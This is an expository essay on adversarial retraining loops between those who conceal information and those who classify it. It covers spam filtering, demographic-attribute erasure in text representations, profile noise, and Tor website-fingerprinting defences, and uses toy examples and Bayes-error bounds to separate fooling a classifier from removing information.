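# Adversarial retraining loops in attribution and detection, and when a defender's advantage lasts

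## Who conceals, who classifies, and what chance accuracy means

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A learned classifier gets its sorting rule from labelled examples. Given enough essays by known authors, it can often identify who wrote an unsigned one. Similar programs can tell which website produced a burst of encrypted traffic, whose voice is on a recording, or whether a language model wrote a paragraph. Jia and Gong (2019) explain in *Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* that these programs work because what a person wants to keep private correlates with something they have let others see. Their examples include political views inferred from page likes and cryptographic keys inferred from the power a device draws.

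In an adversarial retraining loop, people subject to a classifier alter what they let others see, the classifier's owner retrains it on the altered material, and those people alter it again. Spam filtering was an early example. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) recounts how simple word-counting filters did well at first, until spammers learned to pad their messages with harmless words and to break up the words that gave them away with stray punctuation. Once the filters caught those tricks, the spammers moved on to others.

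Research on these loops often finds that a classifier that was right most of the time does no better than guessing after someone alters the inputs. That accuracy figure is consistent with two explanations. The alteration may have destroyed the information the classifier relied on, in which case no later classifier will do better. Or the information may all still be there in a form the classifier wasn't trained on, in which case the protection lasts only until someone retrains it.

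### One round

Call the party that alters the inputs the concealing side, and the party that trains the classifier the classifying side. A round is one change of the alteration followed by one retraining. It goes like this:

1. The classifying side gathers inputs whose true class it knows and trains a classifier on them.
2. The concealing side picks a transformation, meaning a rule for altering inputs before anyone else sees them. It may first try the rule out on some classifier of its own.
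3. Altered inputs reach the old classifier, which nobody has updated. This is the frozen classifier.
4. The classifying side gets hold of altered inputs along with their true classes, either by collecting them or by producing them itself.
5. It trains on these and tests the result on altered inputs that were not in the training set. This is the retrained classifier.

In a toy example, authors A and B write equally many texts, and their writing differs only in that A uses the word "moreover" in 80% of texts and B uses it in 20%. A classifier that labels a text A if it contains the word and B if it doesn't is right 80% of the time. Both authors then start using a tool that deletes "moreover" from any text that has it and inserts it into any text that doesn't. The word now appears in 20% of A's texts and 80% of B's, so without retraining the classifier's accuracy falls to 20%. Retraining on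 altered texts reverses the rule and brings accuracy back to 80%, which cancels the tool's effect.

Dalvi and colleagues formalised this sequence as a game. The classifier is first built as if nobody has tampered with the data, the adversary makes its best response to that classifier, and the classifier's owner then makes a best response to the adversary. The inputs change because of the classifier, whereas in ordinary drift they change for unrelated reasons. The adversary also loses something by changing them, which limits how far it will go. A spammer will not rewrite an email so heavily that it no longer sells the product, and an author will not accept a tool that ruins the essay.

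The reply at step 5 can take several forms. In *NetGuise* (2026), which concerns reshaping traffic to get past a censor, the censor mixes a sample of the previous round's altered traffic with the original training data and trains a new classifier from scratch. *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (Worae, Mastorakis and colleagues, 2026), a study of how household devices can hide their identity on a network, distinguishes this kind of classifier from one that its owner updates in steps as altered traffic comes in. The classifying side can also do more than retrain. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli, gives an example from around 2005, when spammers began putting their text inside images. Filter builders added fingerprints of known spam images and software to read the text in them, spammers covered the images with random noise, and filter builders turned to classifiers based on low-level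 visual features. Biggio and Roli call this pattern reactive and would prefer that designers simulate the attack and the reply to it before releasing a system. Over many rounds, retraining can also cycle, with old tricks coming back into use.

### Two meanings of "defender"

Which side counts as the defender depends on whom the researcher wants to protect. Jia and Gong write about privacy, so their defender is software that adds noise to a user's data, and their attacker is whoever runs the classifier. *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (Zhai, Rusert and colleagues, 2022) assigns the roles the same way, treating an author who disguises a text as the defender. Biggio and Roli are concerned with spam and malware, so their defender is the designer of the system that uses the classifier, and their attackers are people trying to evade it.

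In work on network traffic, the defender can be either the person who conceals or the one who classifies. Cherubin (2017), in *Bayes, not Naïve*, studies website fingerprinting, the practice of working out which page someone is loading from the size, timing and direction of encrypted packets. There, a user who disguises the packets is using a defence. In *NetGuise*, a user doing much the same thing is the evader, and the censor is the defender.

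The terms "attacker" and "defender" also have moral connotations. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that security researchers habitually call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker, including pro-democracy protesters hiding their faces from a surveillance state. A face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. When the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme to make machine learning "incapable of being deceived", they asked by whom. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, reviewed the impact statements in adversarial machine learning papers from one large conference and concluded that most of the researchers considered attackers bad and defenders good. "The defender's advantage" can therefore mean that people succeed in hiding or that they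 fail to, so the phrase is useful only when the writer specifies which.

### What each side knows

The classifying side's performance at step 5 depends on what it knows about the transformation. This section distinguishes four states of knowledge.

The classifying side may not know that anyone has altered anything. Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Voice Conversion-Based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers*, call this attacker Ignorant and complain that earlier studies of disguised speech had considered no other kind. An Ignorant attacker keeps using its frozen classifier because it has no reason to change it.

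Whoever runs the classifier may know that a text has been disguised without knowing which method was used. Zhai and colleagues model this as a pool of known text-disguising programs, one of which the author has used. The natural response is to train the classifier on output from the whole pool.

The classifying side may know which transformation is in use. It then knows what kind of altered text to train on, but it still has to get examples. If the program that performs the transformation is private, the classifying side may have to wait until altered texts with known authors turn up, or build an imitation of the program.

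The classifying side may instead be able to run the transformation itself. It can then produce labelled examples with little effort by putting material whose true class it knows through the program, and train on the output. Cherubin's attacker does this by loading web pages on his own computer with the defence switched on. Nearly anyone can do the same when the software is open source.

Real cases do not always fit exactly into one of the four. Many programs let each user choose settings, such as the target voice in a voice converter. Srivastava and colleagues therefore define a Semi-Informed attacker, who knows the method and how users choose the settings but not the settings themselves, and an Informed attacker, who also knows the settings. The Semi-Informed attacker can run the software repeatedly without reproducing exactly what one user did. Attackers can also be mistaken, and Zhai and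 colleagues include one who takes an untouched text for a disguised one and another who prepares for the wrong program.

The toy case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the classifying side knows that the authors picked one of two tools, one that inverts the use of "moreover" and one that leaves it alone, and considers the two equally likely. "Moreover" is then no evidence of who wrote a text, and the classifying side can expect only 50% accuracy under any rule. If it learns which tool the authors picked, it can expect 80% on the same texts. It could identify the tool just as well from a modest batch of labelled texts.

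A tool could instead toss a coin for each text to decide whether to invert. The classifying side would still be at 50% accuracy after reading all the source code, because the code does not contain the results of the tosses. In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026), which covers spying through the power consumption of a shared chip, applies the principle to a perturbation that follows a published rule with no randomness, and classes it as obfuscation rather than a robust defence. I think that is right for any fixed public rule whose effects a classifier can learn to account for.

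Randomness alone does not guarantee concealment either. In one test, Worae and colleagues train a classifier on camouflaged traffic, then apply it to traffic from a new random run of the same camouflage. If the random choices still leave devices looking different from one another on average, the same difference will appear in the new run, and the classifier can still use it.

The concealing side also has gaps in its knowledge. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "white-box" for full knowledge of the model and its training data, "black-box" for little or no knowledge, perhaps with the ability to submit queries, and "grey-box" for anything in between. Biggio and Roli add that even an attacker with "zero knowledge" knows something, since anyone trying to evade a malware detector knows at least that it detects malware.

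In privacy cases, the concealing side usually cannot see the classifier it has to beat. Jia and Gong's defender therefore trains its own surrogate classifier, designs the noise against it, and relies on transfer, meaning that a change designed against one classifier also works on another. One reason this can succeed, according to NIST, is that different models trained for the same task tend to draw partly overlapping boundaries between classes. In the toy case, any classifier trained on A and B will rely on "moreover", so a change that beats the surrogate also beats the real one. If A and B had also differed in their use of semicolons, a surrogate that counted only words would have missed that difference.

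### Chance and the best achievable accuracy

Chance accuracy is the accuracy of guessing without looking at the input. It is 50% for two equally likely classes and 1% for a hundred equally likely websites. Best achievable accuracy is the highest accuracy any classifier could reach on the given inputs. Statisticians usually work with the Bayes error, which is one minus the best achievable accuracy.

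What fixes the best achievable accuracy is how far apart the two classes are as probability distributions. Write p(x) for the probability that a text by A looks like x, and q(x) for the same probability for B. The total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. In the toy case, x has only two values, word present and word absent, so TV = ½(|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6.

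The best possible classifier gives each input the label that is likelier for it. With equally likely classes its accuracy is ½ Σ max(p(x), q(x)). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, and p and q each add up to 1, so the sum of the maxima is 1 + TV. Hence

best accuracy = (1 + TV)/2

which for the two authors is 1.6/2, or 80%. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) gives the same result in terms of error, ½ − ½TV, and labels it folklore.

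The authors could also try three other tools. The first replaces "moreover" with "furthermore", a word neither author otherwise uses. The second includes or omits "moreover" based on a coin toss, regardless of what the author wrote. The third does the same to a randomly chosen half of the texts and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Tool | A's texts with the marker | B's texts with the marker | TV | Frozen classifier | Best achievable |
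|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 80% | 80% |
| Inverts "moreover" | 20% | 80% | 0.6 | 20% | 80% |
| Replaces it with "furthermore" | 80%, as "furthermore" | 20%, as "furthermore" | 0.6 | 50% | 80% |
| Coin flip in half the texts | 65% | 35% | 0.3 | 65% | 65% |
| Coin flip in every text | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The replacement tool and the full coin flip both reduce the frozen classifier's accuracy to exactly 50%. After the replacement, the classifier never finds "moreover", so it labels every text B and is right about the half that B wrote. Retraining it once brings accuracy back to 80%. Retraining doesn't help after the full coin flip, because there is no pattern left to learn.

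Partial concealment still helps, because no classifier can exceed 65% accuracy on a single text. But if the classifying side has three texts that it knows are by the same author, a majority vote over them is right about 72% of the time, and more texts raise accuracy further. If concealment reduces accuracy to 50%, more texts don't help.

The formula assumes equally likely classes, and accuracy is harder to interpret when they aren't. Suppose A writes nine texts in ten. Even with no tool in use, the best classifier now labels every text A, because a text without "moreover" is still more likely to be A's. It scores 90%, the same as always guessing A without reading the text, although the two authors' habits differ as much as before. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) gives the version for unequal classes, which weights each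 distribution by how common its class is before taking the distance.

### Fooling a classifier and removing what it uses

Inverting "moreover" fools a classifier by making its answers wrong, but it doesn't remove information. Removing information means bringing the distributions closer together, which lowers the total variation distance (TV) between them and, with it, the maximum accuracy any classifier can reach.

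Experiments can show that information is present much more easily than they can show that it is gone. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves that the total variation distance (TV) between two equally likely classes is at least 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy of any classifier. Apart from sampling error, 80% accuracy on altered texts therefore shows that TV is at least 0.6, while 50% accuracy shows only that TV is at least zero, which is always true. The frozen classifier's 20% is also informative, because reversing its answers gives 80%. A score well below chance is thus a sign that the concealing side has left much of the information in place.

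An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Such changes usually fool the classifier without removing the information it needs. In the standard image case, the change is so small that people still recognise the picture, so the information needed to identify it is still there. The next classifier may or may not use it.

Such a classifier is usually built through adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and include them with their correct labels. This resembles running many rounds of the loop inside one laboratory, with the classifying side playing both parts. NIST counts it among the few defenses against adversarial examples that have held up, but notes that it requires extra computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs. The training examples also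 have to anticipate the changes that will appear in later inputs. For example, training on inverted uses of "moreover" does not help if the later change involves "furthermore".

Some recent papers explicitly distinguish the two kinds of test. The chip study says that testing a frozen classifier shows whether altered inputs have moved away from what the classifier learned, but not whether the alteration withstands someone who knows about it. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) ask whether the word-splitting component of a language model reveals which texts were used to build it. They warn that a defence can remove one statistic while leaving the underlying signal intact.

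A retrained classifier that stays at chance is better evidence, but it is still one classifier that measures particular things. For website fingerprinting, Cherubin estimates a lower bound on the Bayes error for a chosen set of features, meaning the numerical summaries of traffic that a classifier works from. In the limit of plentiful data, the bound covers every classifier that uses those features, but not one that uses a better feature. After the "furthermore" tool, a classifier that counts only "moreover" will stay at 50% however often it is retrained. The classifying side can even switch to another kind of input. In a scenario that Albert and colleagues sketched in 2020, a state that repeatedly fails to recognize protesters because of masks and patterned clothing starts identifying them by their gait instead of their faces.

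When a transformation has actually removed information, it also protects against classifiers built later. *TrustCLIP* (2026), which alters the features that an image model extracts so that others cannot reconstruct the picture, relies on the data-processing inequality, under which no decoder can recover more about the original than the altered features contain. This limit applies to every later attacker, but the inequality does not establish how much information a particular transformation has removed, and neither does the failure of a few decoders. Guaranteed limits on every classifier come from arguments about the transformation itself. In the coin-flip case, for example, the tool's output does not depend on what the author wrote, so no experiment is necessary.

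## Hiding a personal attribute from a classifier trained alongside

Nobody can work out on paper what a neural network with millions of weights conceals, so people who train one to hide something usually check it with a classifier. A common method is to train the two together, so that one network learns to hide an attribute while a second learns to detect it. The developers take the second network's failure as a sign that the attribute is gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that a new classifier could still detect the attribute.

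The researchers were concerned with fairness. An employer or insurer who uses software to read applicants' text may not want its decisions to depend on race, gender or age. Leaving those fields off the form doesn't achieve this, because the way people write correlates with all three. The defender is therefore the side hiding the attribute. It alters the representation, the list of numbers that a network computes from the text, rather than the text itself.

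### An adversary inside the training

The system has three parts. An encoder, h, reads a tweet x word by word and outputs a representation of it. A main classifier, c, uses the representation to predict a label y for some useful task. An adversary, adv, uses the same representation to predict the protected attribute z. Write L for the loss, a number that is high when a network gives the correct label a low probability. Training pursues two objectives at once:

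adversary: choose adv to minimise L(adv(h(x)), z)

encoder and main classifier: choose h and c to minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), z)

Because of the minus sign, the adversary and the encoder have opposing objectives. The adversary learns to detect the attribute, while the encoder learns to help the main classifier and raise the adversary's loss.

Networks learn from gradients, which pass backwards through the layers and indicate how to change each weight to lower the loss. To train all three parts together, Elazar and Goldberg put a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. This layer does nothing on the forward pass but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass, so the signal that makes the adversary better at detecting the attribute also makes the encoder better at hiding it. The number λ sets how much hiding counts relative to the main task.

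Every training step is thus a small round in which both sides change slightly. But the encoder can meet its objective without removing the information. An adversary with no information gives each of two labels 50% and has a moderate loss, while one that is confidently wrong has a much higher loss. The encoder can therefore gain more by making the adversary's current rule give wrong answers, as the tool that inverted "moreover" did, than by removing what the rule relies on. The adversary then adjusts, the encoder changes again, and the two may keep repeating this cycle.

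### The fresh attacker

After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its representations. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and test tweets. They describe this as the worst case for an attacker, because the adversary had already helped remove the attribute from these representations.

They used tweets because they knew of no public hiring or credit data with the necessary labels. For race, they took a collection whose compilers had estimated each author's race from location and vocabulary, and kept only estimates with more than 80% confidence. These labels actually separate African-American English from Standard American English, which made race unusually easy to detect, and a classifier trained directly to predict it was 83.9% accurate. Gender and age (18–34 versus 35 and over) came from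 a second collection covering 436 Twitter users. The main tasks were to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis and whether it had mentioned another user. They deleted the emojis and mentions from the text beforehand. Each experiment had at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets, balanced so that guessing would be 50% accurate on every label.

With race as the attribute and sentiment as the task, the adversary's accuracy hovered around 50% for most of the training and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. The fresh attacker reached 56.0%. The seven-point gap is small but much larger than the standard error, which is about half a point with 10,000 test tweets. On balanced classes, 56% accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.12, while the adversary's score was compatible with a distance near zero. When Elazar and Goldberg repeated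 the test with 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%.

| Main task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Main task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
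| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some information about the attribute in every case. For gender, it cut the attacker's lead over guessing only from 10.1 points to 8.5, even though the adversary scored close to 50%. The 63.1% for race with the mention task is a slightly weaker example, because the reported gap implies that the adversary was about four points away from 50%, which might have made a careful developer suspicious.

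Elazar and Goldberg point out that an earlier paper on private text representations reported only the adversary's accuracy. They advise never relying on that number and training a separate attacker afterwards, preferably on unseen data.

### Stronger adversaries

They then tried to close the gap. Enlarging the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to between 500 and 8,000 did not help with race and sentiment. It lowered the attacker's accuracy on gender from 58.5% to 55.4% at 8,000 units, and on age from 57.3% to 54.3% at 500. But with 5,000 units the attacker's accuracy on age was 60.2%, higher than with no adversary. A larger λ also helped with gender and age but not with race, where tripling it raised the attacker's accuracy to 60.2% and quintupling it reduced the main classifier's accuracy to chance.

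On race, training against several adversaries with different random starting weights worked best. The attacker's accuracy was 57.4% with two adversaries, 56.5% with three and 54.8% with five. With ten, the main classifier never learned its task. Elazar and Goldberg also tried reinitialising the adversary's weights every few passes, training the adversary before its gradients reached the encoder, and adding layers, but none of these changes improved on the other methods. Results varied enough between settings that a difference of a point or two means little, but no setting brought the attacker down to 50%.

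The classifier leaked more about race when race and sentiment were correlated in its training data. In one version, 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one racial group, and 80% of those with the opposite sentiment came from the other. The attacker, still trained and tested on balanced data, identified the racial group with 73.5% accuracy when the classifier was trained without an adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five.

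### Why the adversary missed it

The adversary's limited capacity can't be the main explanation, because the attacker detected the attribute with the same architecture. A larger adversary might still have helped by adapting faster, but there is no sign of that in the race results.

Overfitting to the training tweets doesn't explain the leak either. If the encoder had learned to remove race information from only those tweets, an attacker trained and tested on them should have scored 50%. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the training set and tested them on the rest. The attackers scored 62.2% for race with the sentiment task and 64.3% with the mention task.

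The adversary may lag behind an encoder that changes at every step, or the encoder may have learned a concealment that works only against the particular weights it trained with. These explanations are hard to separate. The scores of 49.0% and 56.0% show that the final adversary was not the best its architecture could do against the final encoder, so it was out of date in at least that sense. The gain from using five adversaries suggests that the concealment was fitted to one opponent, since a change that misleads one set of weights need not mislead five. But five adversaries also put more total pressure on the encoder. If the concealment was fitted to the adversary's weights, reinitialising them should have helped. It didn't, but an adversary with new random weights also starts out further behind. None of the variants they describe holds the encoder fixed after each change until the adversary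 stops improving, which would be a more decisive test.

Rare words seem to account for part of the leak. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race and sentiment experiment ten times from different random starts. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776. The tweets that attackers labelled consistently used words that were rarer in the training data than the words in tweets that split the attackers evenly. The proposed explanation is that a word typical of one group may appear too rarely for training to neutralise it.

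### Erasing what a linear classifier can use

Another approach replaces the adversary with a proof that covers a whole family of classifiers. A linear classifier decides by a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average representation. The "if" direction follows from two facts. Replacing the predictions within a class by their average never raises the expected convex loss, and a linear predictor's average prediction is its prediction for the average input. When the class averages are equal, this replacement gives every input the same prediction, so a constant guess does at least as well as the linear predictor.

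Their eraser, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible in mean square:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. An attribute with two values has at most one such direction to remove. Belrose and colleagues applied this to short biographies encoded by the language model BERT. A standard linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell to chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

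The guarantee limits only the loss of linear classifiers, which leaves a lot uncovered. Suppose A's representation is a single number, −1 or +1 with equal probability, and B's is always 0. Both average 0, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way learns nothing, but the rule "A unless the number is 0" is right every time. Even a cut-off at 0.5 would be right 75% of the time, because the theorem doesn't limit the accuracy of a hand-picked threshold. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar toy example, in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE.

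He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to four image models' representations of face photographs, for 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where chance is 0.5. A linear classifier trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new people, linear classifiers averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the image model, slightly above chance because averages estimated from a sample are inexact. Small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903. A developer who checks LEACE with a linear classifier on the fitting data will therefore always get a perfect result, however much information about the attribute remains.

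In their hospital example, the hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide which patients have a chest tube, since that reveals past treatment. Most tubes are in patients with a collapsed lung, so the diagnosis alone predicts a tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, an attacker could still pick out the patients with tubes among those with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. The overall score makes the representation look safe, because an attacker who had only the representation got 0.804, less than the diagnosis alone gives.

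Even a representation that is completely independent of the attribute can leak in this way. He and colleagues give an example in which diagnosis and tube are, in effect, independent coin flips, and the representation records only whether they match. The representation alone provides no evidence about the tube, but anyone who also knows the diagnosis can work out the tube exactly. Adding the diagnosis raises the best achievable accuracy in predicting the tube from 50% to 100%.

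Several recent methods aim to stop nonlinear classifiers as well. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested some of them on tweets from the race collection that Elazar and Goldberg used, and reported the result of the strongest of several nonlinear attackers. With BERT fine-tuned for the main task, the best earlier method left the strongest attacker 12 points above chance when the task was predicting mentions and 13 when it was predicting sentiment. Their method, Obliviator, repeatedly lowers a measure of statistical dependence between the representation and the attribute. It brought the strongest attacker close to chance, with little loss on the main task when it could use that task's labels. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, also reduced nonlinear classifiers to near chance in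 some configurations, and found that the attribute became harder to recover as they kept fewer dimensions of the representation.

All of these scores still apply only to particular attackers. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) prove that an ideal version of their method would hide the attribute from every classifier and keep all other information. The proof assumes exact independence and perfect reconstruction, and they acknowledge that real training may achieve neither. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that only someone who knows in detail how the data arose could feasibly block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the data. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

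### Noise in a public profile

People don't control the encoder when someone else collects their data, but they can change the data. In *AttriGuard*, Jia and Gong (2018) designed a defence that would make these changes for users of online services. They tested it on the app ratings of 16,238 Google Play users. The classifier's task was to predict from a user's ratings which of 25 cities the user lived in or had lived in. Always naming the most common city was right 10% of the time, while ordinary classifiers were right 39% to 44% of the time.

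AttriGuard has no access to the user's true city. Its surrogate classifier learns from users who publish theirs. For each of the 25 cities, AttriGuard searches for the fewest rating changes that make the surrogate predict that city, altering one rating at a time and choosing whichever moves the surrogate's output furthest. It then draws a city at random and applies the changes for that city. The probability of drawing city i is

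M_i = p_i / (a·n_i + b)

where p_i is a target such as the city's share of users, n_i is the number of ratings to change, and a and b are constants that keep the average number of changes within a budget. Cities that need many changes therefore come up less often than their target.

The draw resembles the coin flip of the toy case, but it randomises only the surrogate's answer. Users had rated 23 apps on average, and AttriGuard needed to change only about four ratings. The defence depends on these changes also fooling the real classifier, and in the experiments they transferred well. With three or four changes on average, several attackers did worse than they would have by always guessing the most common city. When the surrogate and the attacker's classifier learned from entirely different users, the attacker was still right less than 15% of the time, compared with about 10% when they learned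 from the same users.

Jia and Gong also tested attackers who knew about the defence. One ran AttriGuard on the training users and trained a neural network on the noisy profiles. Similar retraining undid the "moreover" tool, but here it barely helped. Jia and Gong attribute this to a known weakness of adversarial training against noise built up over many steps. If they are right, the attack failed at least as much because of its training method as because the noise removed information, and a better method might succeed. Another attacker first smoothed the table of ratings, keeping only broad patterns across users. Its accuracy fell most slowly as the noise grew, but smoothing lowered its accuracy on unaltered profiles to 27%, and it too approached the 10% baseline.

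None of this limits how well the best possible attacker could do. Defences with such a guarantee exist, but their computation grows exponentially with the number of items a user could rate, which in this dataset was 10,000 apps. In their 2019 chapter, Jia and Gong expect an arms race. Attackers could learn to spot altered profiles and use a separate classifier for them, or adopt classifiers that are harder to fool, which would force users to change more ratings. Defenders could compute their noise against several surrogate classifiers at once. A social network could also add fake users with misleading profiles so that outside attackers train on bad data, though attackers could then screen out fake accounts.

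AttriGuard also covers only one release of a profile. If it drew a new city each time a user published an update, an attacker who had saved the earlier versions could compare them and see which ratings kept changing.

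## Hiding which website a Tor user visits

AttriGuard's attackers could learn only from users who chose to publish their city. An eavesdropper on web traffic can collect labelled examples much more easily, by loading pages and recording the packets. Much of the research on whether a defence can withstand such an eavesdropper concerns Tor, a network that people use to hide which websites they visit.

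Tor passes a user's traffic through three relays run by volunteers. The first relay knows the user's address, the last knows the destination, and layers of encryption keep any single relay from learning both. An eavesdropper who can see the traffic between the user and the first relay could be the user's internet provider, someone on the same wireless network or the operator of that relay. The eavesdropper already knows who the user is and wants to know which site they are visiting. The user is therefore the defender and does the concealing, while the eavesdropper is the attacker and does the classifying.

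### What encryption leaves visible

Tor cuts data into cells of 512 bytes, so the size of a single cell reveals nothing. But Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor*, list a good deal that still varies from site to site, including the number of packets, their order, their direction and the gaps between them. The simplest useful record has +1 for each outgoing packet and −1 for each incoming one. A page load might begin

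+1, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1, +1, −1

Researchers call a run of packets in one direction a burst, so the same record written as bursts is +2, −4, +1, −1. A page with many large images produces long incoming bursts, and a page that loads dozens of small scripts produces many short ones.

The standard attack since 2018 has been Deep Fingerprinting (DF), a neural network that learns its own features from the list of directions. It identifies about 98% of undefended visits to 95 popular sites. A later network, Var-CNN, does about as well and can also use timing. Most of these experiments assume a closed world, in which the user visits only sites on the attacker's list. With 95 sites, a random guess would be right about 1% of the time. Real users also visit other sites, which makes the attack harder. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Single Perspective*, cite a study of real Tor traffic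 in which accuracy could exceed 95% when the attacker monitored five popular sites but fell below 80% with 25.

A defence can add dummy packets or delay real ones, but it can't drop real packets without breaking the page. Researchers measure the added traffic as bandwidth overhead, where 58% means 58 dummy packets for every 100 real ones.

Tor's code is public, including any defence built into it, so an attacker can produce labelled examples as Cherubin's attacker does, by loading the listed sites with the defence switched on. *Mockingbird* (Rahman, Imani and colleagues, 2019) points out that the attacker therefore has the advantage of moving after the defender.

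WTF-PAD, a 2016 defence, inserts dummy packets into unusually long gaps between packets. Its designers reported that it cut the accuracy of k-NN, an attack that uses hand-picked features, from 92% to 17%. DF, trained on padded traffic, later reached 90%. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues write in *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2021) that Tor stopped implementing WTF-PAD after this result. When Rahman and colleagues compared attacks on WTF-PAD traffic, k-NN scored 17%, CUMUL, which also uses hand-picked features, scored 55%, and Var-CNN scored 90%.

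### Adversarial traffic before and after retraining

Rahman and colleagues first tried ordinary adversarial examples. They adapted a well-known method by Carlini and Wagner, which was designed for images. For a recording x from site y, it looks for the padding δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where f(x′) = F(x′)_y − max F(x′)_i over the other sites i

Here F(x′)_i is a surrogate classifier's score for site i. The first term keeps the padding small. The second falls as a wrong site's score overtakes the correct site's, and c sets the balance between the terms. The surrogate was a simple neural network, and the test covered 83 sites with 62% overhead.

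| Classifier | Unaltered traffic | Frozen classifier, altered traffic | Retrained classifier, altered traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 92% | 2% | 91% |
| DF | 98% | 3% | 97% |
| CUMUL | 92% | 31% | 91% |

The defence worked very well, but only against the frozen classifiers. It transferred almost perfectly from the surrogate to DF, whose accuracy fell to 3%, close to the 1.2% expected by chance. Retraining then recovered all but one percentage point of the accuracy each classifier had lost. The padding had changed each site's traffic enough that the old classifiers misidentified it, but the sites were still about as easy to tell apart as before.

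Rahman and colleagues think that following the surrogate's gradient leads to predictable padding, which a retrained classifier can learn. Mockingbird, the defence they built instead, steers towards randomly chosen recordings of other sites. It uses a neural network, the detector, only to decide when to stop. For each page load it does the following:

1. Write the recording as burst lengths b₁, b₂, …, bₙ. Draw a random pool of recordings from other sites, and take as the target the one closest to this recording in Euclidean distance.
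2. Lengthen every burst that is shorter than the target's matching burst. If the target's burst has length tᵢ and D is the distance between the two recordings, the increase is α(tᵢ − bᵢ)/D, where α sets the step size. Leave the other bursts alone, since shortening them would mean dropping real packets.
3. Run the detector on the result. Stop if it no longer picks the true site and its confidence has fallen below a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.01.
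4. Otherwise go back to step 2, for up to 500 repetitions. If the recording has almost stopped changing and the detector still picks the true site, draw a new pool and head for a new target from wherever the padding has got to.

The result doesn't have to resemble the target's site, and the process usually stops well before it does. The defence normally moves two visits to the same page towards different targets, so an attacker who collects defended traffic finds each site's recordings scattered in several directions.

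In the main tests, the detector was a weaker network than the attacker's, and the attacker trained on traffic that Mockingbird had altered. Some tests used ordinary full-duplex traffic, in which both ends can send at the same time. Others used half-duplex traffic, in which only one end sends at a time. This slows browsing but gives the defence more control over bursts. The targets came either from sites the detector had been trained on or from other sites.

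| Defence and setting | Overhead | DF | Var-CNN | Higher top-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mockingbird, full-duplex, familiar targets | 58% | 42% | 35% | 56% |
| Mockingbird, full-duplex, unfamiliar targets | 58% | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| Mockingbird, half-duplex, familiar targets | 62% | 41% | 33% | 57% |
| Mockingbird, half-duplex, unfamiliar targets | 70% | 38% | 30% | 54% |
| WTF-PAD, full-duplex | 64% | 86% | 90% | 95% |

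Rahman and colleagues report 38% to 58% accuracy after retraining, a range that covers DF in all four settings. At 58% overhead, DF's accuracy ranges from 42% to 58%, and Var-CNN's reaches 62%. Rahman and colleagues consider unfamiliar targets the more conservative test.

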